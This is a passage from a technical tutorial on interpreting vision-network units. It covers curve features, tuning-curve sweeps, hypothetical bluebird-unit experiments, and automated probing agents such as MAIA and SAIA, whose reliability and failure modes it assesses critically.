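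A layer can represent curves at a given orientation even if no single neuron's response peaks there. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the same layer and found features that filled several of the gaps. The information about those curves was spread over several neurons.

Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. With a stronger penalty on the number of active features, the feature for both orientations became weaker and the two single-orientation features became stronger. This suggests that the neuron combines two separate curve detectors, in which case its two peaks need two labels. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, so we cannot say how many two-peaked neurons would split this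 way.

Vision transformers also contain curve features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) presents SAE features from the second layer of a transformer that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover the circle. The case study is short, but it makes "curve detector" a more plausible label for a transformer unit than results from InceptionV1 alone would. The same paper describes a first-layer feature that responds to L-shaped corners when they line up with the grid of image patches, but not when they fall across several patches. Anyone measuring a transformer unit's tuning should therefore repeat the sweep at several positions, because rotating a shape also changes how it falls on the grid.

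*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that the separate curve units in InceptionV1 all reflect one continuous structure. The researchers replaced the usual SAE with a block-sparse featurizer. Each block is a small group of directions that switch on together, so it gives both the strength of a concept and its position within a range of variations, while an SAE feature gives only one number. When the researchers showed the network synthetic curves, one block stayed active at every orientation, and its output traced a closed loop as the curve turned.

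They split this loop into harmonics, which are components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on during a full turn. The first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variation. A unit whose activation is a weighted sum of the block's outputs would then have a tuning curve of the form

$$a(\theta) = b + c_1\cos(\theta - \phi_1) + c_2\cos\big(2(\theta - \phi_2)\big) + c_3\cos\big(3(\theta - \phi_3)\big) + \dots$$

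Suppose only the first two harmonics matter, their peaks coincide and $b$ is zero. If $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.5$, the unit returns 1.5 for its preferred curve and −0.5 for the same curve upside down. The negative response becomes zero if the network removes negative values. If $c_1 = 0.2$ and $c_2 = 1$, the two responses are 1.2 and 0.8. If $c_1 = 0$, they are equal, and the tuning curve repeats every 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of curve units in InceptionV1 repeat every 180 degrees.

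To check that the higher harmonics were real, they gave the same block an artificial signal containing only the first harmonic and matched noise. The second and third harmonics each accounted for only 0.04 percent of the variation, which rules out noise and the block itself as the source. This does not show that any particular unit's response repeats every 180 degrees, because a set of units with one narrow peak each would also produce higher harmonics, since a single cosine is too broad to describe a narrow peak. To show that, we need the unit's own tuning curve over the full circle.

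If Fel and colleagues are right, "curve facing up" can still be an accurate label for a unit, but the unit is one of many that sample a continuous quantity. The peak and width of the unit's tuning describe where it samples that quantity, but they do not mark a natural boundary between kinds of curve. Other units probably carry much of the same information.

### Rotating whole objects

Tuning curves become harder to interpret when the stimulus is an object. Tripp rotated pictures of a staple, a shoe, a car and a banana and recorded the responses of units in the second-to-last layer of AlexNet. Most of the tuning curves had several peaks. Tripp also rotated three-dimensional models of a bent wire, a scooter and a human head around a vertical axis, and most curves again had several peaks in both AlexNet and VGG-16.

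In earlier experiments with similar objects, neurons in monkey IT cortex usually had one preferred orientation. A minority responded to two views about 180 degrees apart that were roughly mirror images, and very few responded equally to all views. Some AlexNet units also had pairs of narrow peaks, which Tripp thought might be due to mirror-flipped training images. The units Tripp plotted clearly differed from the IT neurons, but he plotted only up to ten strongly responding units per object in each layer and did not count how many had several peaks, so the comparison does not give the exact size of the difference.

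A unit with several peaks may still be responding to one feature. Turning a shoe changes the orientation of every edge as well as the position of the toe and heel. A unit that responds to long horizontal edges would respond when the sole is at the bottom and again half a turn later. These two peaks would become one if the responses were plotted against the orientation of the edge instead of the rotation of the shoe.

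### Choosing what to vary

A tuning curve can only show the effect of a property the experimenter thought to vary. When the stimulus is a curved line, orientation and radius are obvious choices, and researchers have found useful measures for somewhat more complex shapes. For example, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, report many units that prefer a particular boundary curvature wherever the shape appears. There is no standard list of properties to vary for a unit labelled "bluebird". *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) mentions three properties that other researchers had found by hand in a deeper layer of InceptionV1, and that few people would have listed in advance: the number of fruit, the number of people and how blurred foliage looks.

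A flat tuning curve may mean that the unit is invariant, or that we varied the wrong thing. Olah and colleagues mention a unit in layer 3b that Network Dissection matched most closely to "cat" but that appears to detect whiskers pointing left. Changing a cat's ears or coat colour might not affect this unit, while mirroring the picture could remove most of its response.

A tuning curve with a clear peak can also mislead. Unit 406 in layer 4a looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Cammarata and colleagues examined photographs that activated it and found the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. They concluded that the unit is better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. The useful properties to vary would therefore be the tilt and shape of a cup's rim.

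A curve can also be flat because the unit's response stays near zero or near its maximum. If the bluebird unit needs feathers, changing the hue of a plain silhouette will leave its response near zero throughout. A clear bluebird may already produce the maximum response. It is best to start from an image that produces about half the response to a bluebird photograph, and to repeat the sweep from several such images. A sweep in steps of 30 degrees can also miss a peak with a half-width of 10 degrees.

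Five properties with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, so screening is even more useful here than in a factorial test. Sweeping each property alone takes about 50 images, and the two properties with the largest effects can then be varied together on a grid.

### A colour-by-outline sweep for the bluebird unit

The factorial test of the bluebird unit found a large effect of colour and a small combined effect of the other differences between a bird and a toy car. A grid of drawings can show how the response changes as the colour shifts from blue to grey, and how much the outline contributes by itself.

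To change the outline gradually, we mix the two objects' centre-to-edge distances $d$ in every direction $\alpha$:

$$d_m(\alpha) = (1-m)\,d_{\text{car}}(\alpha) + m\,d_{\text{bird}}(\alpha)$$

At $m = 0$ the outline is a car and at $m = 1$ it is a bird. This works only if a line from the centre crosses the edge once in each direction, so we leave out the bird's legs. We then rescale every shape to the same area, place it on the same background and fill it with an even colour, which goes from grey to blue at matched brightness. Suppose the average responses, as fractions of the response to bluebird photographs, are:

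| Outline | Grey | 25% blue | 50% blue | 75% blue | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Halfway | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Bird | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Most of the rise in the unit's response happens between 50 and 75 percent blue. The factorial test could not have shown this because it included only the two ends of the range. The response to colour is almost all-or-nothing, so a dull or badly lit bluebird could produce very little response. Testing smaller steps between 50 and 75 percent would show how abrupt the change is.

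The outline has little effect at any colour. Changing a blue car into a blue bird raises the response by 0.08 here, compared with 0.20 in the factorial test. The other 0.12 may come from features that these drawings lack, such as feathers and a beak. Adding greyscale plumage, tinted to the same colours, would test this.

The table doesn't show whether the unit prefers blue or responds to any vivid colour, because the colours become both bluer and more vivid from left to right. To separate these explanations, we sweep the hue around the colour wheel while keeping brightness and vividness constant. On the common wheel, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240, pure blue is much darker than pure green, so we need to correct the brightness at every step. If the response stays high at every hue, the unit responds to vivid colours in general. A peak at 220 degrees with a half-width of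 25 degrees would mean that it responds to blues, and its response to a turquoise bird at 180 degrees would be less than half its peak.

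## Generating and editing probe images automatically

In every test so far, a person has had to think of a cue, make the images and decide what to try next. A language-model agent can do much of this work. An agent is a program in which a language model writes code, reads what the code returns and chooses the next step. For a unit labelled "bluebird", a run might go as follows:

1. The agent retrieves the images that activate the unit most, which show bluebirds on branches.
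2. It lists candidate cues, such as blue plumage, the outline of a small bird and the branch.
3. It has an image generator draw a red bird on a branch and a blue mug on a table, or has an image editor recolour a bluebird.
4. It reads the unit's activation on each image.
5. It drops the cues that made no difference, proposes new ones and repeats the process until a description fits the results.

*LINE* also generates images over several rounds, but it scores whole labels, whereas an agent can request a pair of images that differ in one cue.

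### An agent for single units

MAIA applied this loop to single units in 2024. It runs on GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, and has these tools:

- a search for the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most, with the active regions highlighted
- an image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5
- an image editor, InstructPix2Pix, which follows written instructions
- a second copy of GPT-4V, which describes images without seeing the hypotheses
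- a log of earlier results

The second copy is there to limit confirmation bias, because a model that already suspects blue might describe a greyish bird as blue.

MAIA's developers tested it on 100 units from each of three networks: ResNet-152, a version of CLIP, and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. MILAN labelled the same units from their top images alone, and eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of them with MAIA's tools. For each unit, GPT-4 turned the labels into image prompts, some that should activate the unit and some unrelated. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that best fitted each label. These are the units' average activations on the resulting images:

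| Network | MILAN's labels | MAIA's labels | Researchers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

The averages combine layers with very different results. In the last stage of ResNet-152, images that fitted MAIA's label produced an average activation of 7.10, compared with 1.74 for images that did not. In the first stage, the averages were 0.78 and 0.69, so the labels predicted almost nothing. Gratings test these early units better than images generated from prompts do.

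The developers also built 85 synthetic neurons with known behaviour, using a program that finds named objects in an image. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a bird only when there was also a tree. When human judges compared pairs of descriptions with the true one, they preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73 percent of comparisons and to a researcher's in 53 percent. These figures combine all three kinds of neuron, so they do not measure how often MAIA found both cues of a pair.

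Another experiment tested whether MAIA could distinguish units that respond to an object from units that depend on its surroundings. The developers trained a ResNet-18 on four dog breeds, each usually shown in its own type of setting. MAIA examined 50 units by generating images of the breeds in various settings, and selected 22 that it classed as responding to one breed regardless of setting. A new classifier that used only these 22 units was 83.7 percent accurate when the settings changed, compared with 77.9 percent for one that used all 50 and 70.5 percent for one that used 22 chosen at random.

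This is good evidence that MAIA's judgements were useful, though the conditions were favourable. An earlier version of MAIA's image generator produced the dog pictures, so MAIA's probe images probably resembled the network's training data more closely than usual.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with a newer language model, GPT-4o. Describing 100 units cost about $65 for a ResNet-50 and $116 for a vision transformer. The first run produced no description for about 10 of the ResNet-50 units and about 20 of the vision transformer units. At the ResNet-50 price, describing a layer of 2,048 units would cost about $1,300.

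One way to reduce the work is to test fewer units. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects the few dozen SAE features that a particular task needs, then has an agent name only those.

### Adding a self-check

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, extended MAIA's approach with an agent called SAIA, which tests its own conclusions. SAIA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and works in rounds:

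1. It experiments until it reaches a conclusion, for example that a model gives teddy bears higher scores in educational settings.
2. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts that should produce high scores and ten that should produce low ones. All 20 mention a teddy bear, but only the first ten mention an educational setting. Other details vary.
3. An image generator draws the pictures, and the model under study scores them.
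4. If the two groups have similar average scores, SAIA receives the pictures and scores, looks for a better explanation and starts another round.

In the teddy bear example, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA changed its hypothesis from educational settings to interaction with a child. SAIA can run for up to ten rounds, but most runs ended after two to four.

To find out how often such conclusions are right, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted dependences of 18 kinds. These were five colours, two materials, six settings, four age and gender groups, and a category of states such as an open umbrella. Each model combines an object detector with a detector for the planted attribute. If $o(x)$ is the object detector's score for image $x$, the model returns

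$$c(x) = \begin{cases} o(x) & \text{if the object and the attribute are both present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,o(x) & \text{if only the object is present} \\ \text{a low random score} & \text{if the object is absent} \end{cases}$$

Li and colleagues call $\alpha = 0.9$ strong reliance and $\alpha = 0.5$ weak reliance. They describe $\alpha$ itself as the multiplying factor, but that would make 0.9 the weaker setting, so the formula here multiplies by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a blue-bus detector that scores a blue bus at 0.80 would score a red bus at 0.08.

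They measured the quality of a description with a predictiveness score. They generated ten images that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low, then calculated the share of correct predictions:

$$P = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted result for image $i$, high or low, and $y_i$ is the actual result. If eight of the first ten images score high and nine of the other ten score low, $P$ is 17/20, or 0.85.

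The average score rose over the rounds and approached the score of the true descriptions. SAIA outperformed a MAIA-style agent with the same language model and tools. It also outperformed the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so repeated attempts alone do not explain its advantage.

Some of the rise is expected, because SAIA revises its description until it does well on a very similar check. A comparison by GPT-4 is more independent. When reliance was strong, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the truth than each competitor's in 59 to 62 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no preference. This advantage is much smaller than MAIA's over MILAN with human judges.

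Checking repeatedly with only 20 images can also let a bad description pass by luck. If every prediction were a coin toss, a description would get at least 15 of 20 right about 2 percent of the time. Over ten rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is 19 percent. The final description should therefore be scored on new images that were not used to decide when to stop.

### From model outputs to hidden units

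SAIA tests a model's score for a named object, not a hidden unit's activation. Its loop needs only one number per image, so the activation can replace the score. We would then set the boundary between "high" and "low" using the unit's natural range of activation.

The self-check needs a larger change, because all of its images contain the object. For the bluebird unit of the worked test, it would compare blue birds with birds of other colours and confirm that the unit responds more strongly to the blue ones. It would not include the blue toy car, which showed that the unit's response hardly depends on a bird being present. For a hidden unit, the self-check should also include images with the suspected cue but no bird, and images with neither.

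The benchmark has the same gap. Its models always give a low score when the object is absent, so none of them behaves like a unit that responds to anything blue. The benchmark also has no models that depend on an object's outline or on written words.

### Pairs of cues

Li and colleagues built ten more models with two planted cues each. Five needed both, such as a bench detector that required a wooden bench on a beach. The other five accepted either, such as a wooden bench anywhere or any bench on a beach. This table shows how many models had each result:

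| Agent | Models | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIA | need both | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| SAIA | accept either | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| MAIA-style | need both | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| MAIA-style | accept either | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The self-check helps explain why pairs of cues are harder to find when either cue alone is enough. Suppose the agent has found only "wooden" and tests it on ten wooden benches and ten metal ones, predicting high scores for the wooden benches and low scores for the metal ones. One bench in each group is on a beach, which is the second cue. If a high score requires both cues, nine of the wooden benches score low, so only 11 of the 20 predictions are correct and the agent keeps looking. If either cue is enough, all ten wooden benches and one metal bench score high, so 19 predictions are correct and the agent stops without finding the beach cue.

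Li and colleagues also suggest that SAIA probably stopped once it had found one cue. This can explain at most one of its four failures on the models that accept either cue, because it found neither in the other three. For the bench detector, SAIA concluded that the model preferred traditional park benches in natural settings. Such benches are often wooden, so SAIA seems to have found something that accompanies the cue rather than the cue itself.

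Four successes in one group and one in the other is also weak evidence that the two kinds of pair differ in difficulty, because each group has only five models. If both kinds were equally hard and SAIA succeeded on five of the ten models, a split at least this uneven would occur about a fifth of the time.

Li and colleagues propose a tree-structured search that would force the agent to look for further cues. For the bench detector, after finding "wooden", the agent could generate only metal and plastic benches and look for any that still score high, such as one on a beach.

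### Examples from CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and on a version of YOLOv8, an object detector, trained for autonomous driving. For CLIP, the score was the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". For YOLOv8, it was the detection score. To check SAIA's conclusions, the researchers compared average scores with and without the suspected cue, first on generated images and then on real photographs:

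| Model and target | Suspected cue | Generated, with / without cue | Real, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | view from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

All the differences are in the predicted direction, but the evidence for the classroom is fairly weak. The gap is 0.05 on generated images but only 0.02 on real ones, and we cannot tell whether 0.02 is large without knowing the spread of the scores. The classroom may also be legitimate evidence of the job, since a teacher's appearance often doesn't show what they do.

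The crosswalk result is much larger, particularly on real photographs. However, people on crosswalks may be closer to the camera and less hidden by parked cars than other pedestrians, and either difference could raise the detection score. Painting over the stripes in the same photographs would separate the crosswalk's effect from the effects of these differences. We would also need a control edit that repaints an equal area of plain road.

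### Birds with one substituted attribute

Researchers can also make one set of images and reuse it, instead of generating new images for every unit. *SUB* (2025) introduced a set of generated bird images in which one attribute of a species is replaced with another. The set covers 33 attributes from CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled for features such as colour and pattern.

People checked whether the substitutions had worked. They identified the new attribute correctly 94.0 percent of the time, and were 96.8 percent accurate in not choosing the one it replaced. For the same attributes in CUB, their accuracy was 79.4 percent. This strong manipulation check covers both what the edit should add and what it should remove.

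The images were designed to test concept bottleneck models, which predict attributes and then use them to identify the species. These models reached up to 96.7 percent accuracy on CUB's attributes, but the best model detected the substituted attribute in only 45.7 percent of images. This may be because the models infer an attribute from the rest of the bird. If a species always has the same belly in the training images, a model can predict the belly from the bird's other features.

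We could use such a set to test a unit named after a species by making substitutions in both directions. Suppose these are the bluebird unit's responses, as fractions of its response to unaltered generated bluebirds:

| Attribute | Bluebird without it | Sparrow with it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue back and wings | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Unstriped belly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Short, thin bill | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Blue is largely necessary to activate the unit, and it is nearly sufficient when the rest of the image is a sparrow. The belly and bill matter little by themselves. These images all contain a bird, so we would still need to test the blue car to find out whether the unit also requires a bird.

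In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to SAE features. Their set, synCUB, contains pairs of bird images that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or striped belly. They matched each attribute to a group of features that were active on images with that attribute, because an SAE might represent a striped belly with one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

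They then measured how the features matched to an added attribute changed within a pair. If $z_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is active on the original image and 0 otherwise, $\hat z_i$ is the same for the altered image, and $I$ is the matched group, the response is

$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I} z_i$$

For each pair, the score is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. If the group for "striped belly" switches on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 5, the average score is 0.55. For a cue test, we should use the activations themselves, because a feature that falls from 5.0 to 0.1 still counts as active in this score.

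Klotz and colleagues found that larger sparse autoencoders tended to match the labelled attributes better but respond less reliably when an attribute changed. A feature can therefore match "striped belly" well statistically and still respond poorly when only the stripes change.

### Errors in the images and in the agent

Image generators are worst at producing the unusual combinations that a cue test needs. Stable Diffusion sometimes gives an attribute to the wrong object, so a request for a red bird beside a blue cup might produce a blue bird. InstructPix2Pix often failed at unusual replacements, such as turning a person into a vase. MAIA was instructed to replace things instead of removing them, which avoided only some failures.

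Image generators also add details that the prompt doesn't specify. SAIA's generator almost always produced a man for the prompt "a person wearing a tie". An agent could then mistake a unit's response to men for a response to ties, or miss a dependence on men because nearly every image contained one.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues tested how well SAIA handles such errors by replacing half of its image requests with an empty prompt, which produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80 percent of the affected trials and ignored the pictures or changed its approach. But unrelated pictures are easy to detect, so this result is weak evidence of how SAIA would handle subtler errors, such as an edit that recolours a bird and also thins its beak.

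The second experiment used a tie detector with a planted dependence on a man wearing the tie. The researchers changed "a person" in SAIA's requests to "a man" in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of cases and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the dependence at every setting, but needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. This is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one detector, and SAIA could still ask for a woman explicitly.

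The agent's own expectations are another source of error. MAIA once generated an underwater picture that activated a unit more than any of its top photographs, and it based an overly specific description of the unit on that picture without further tests. Its instructions encouraged this by telling it to revise its hypotheses only when an activation was higher than before. Unexpectedly low activations are often more informative, since they can show that a suspected cue is not enough to activate the unit strongly.

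SAIA also did less well when the planted dependence was unusual, such as an apron detector that preferred men. More rounds improved its descriptions of these dependences too, but they remained less predictive than its descriptions of common associations. SAIA's instructions may also have helped it on the benchmark, which includes models that prefer white objects and models that prefer beaches. The instructions listed types of bias to look for and gave preferences for white dogs and for surfboards on a beach as examples. A dependence on plumage over outline might be harder to find, because nothing in the instructions suggests it.

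None of these experiments measured how much their edits changed besides the intended cue. An agent could control for this by making a sham edit for every real one and having a separate model check each picture before the activation is revealed. A person should still review the pictures behind the final description. Stammer and colleagues also recommend human review of automatically named features, which is manageable for a few dozen features but not for thousands.
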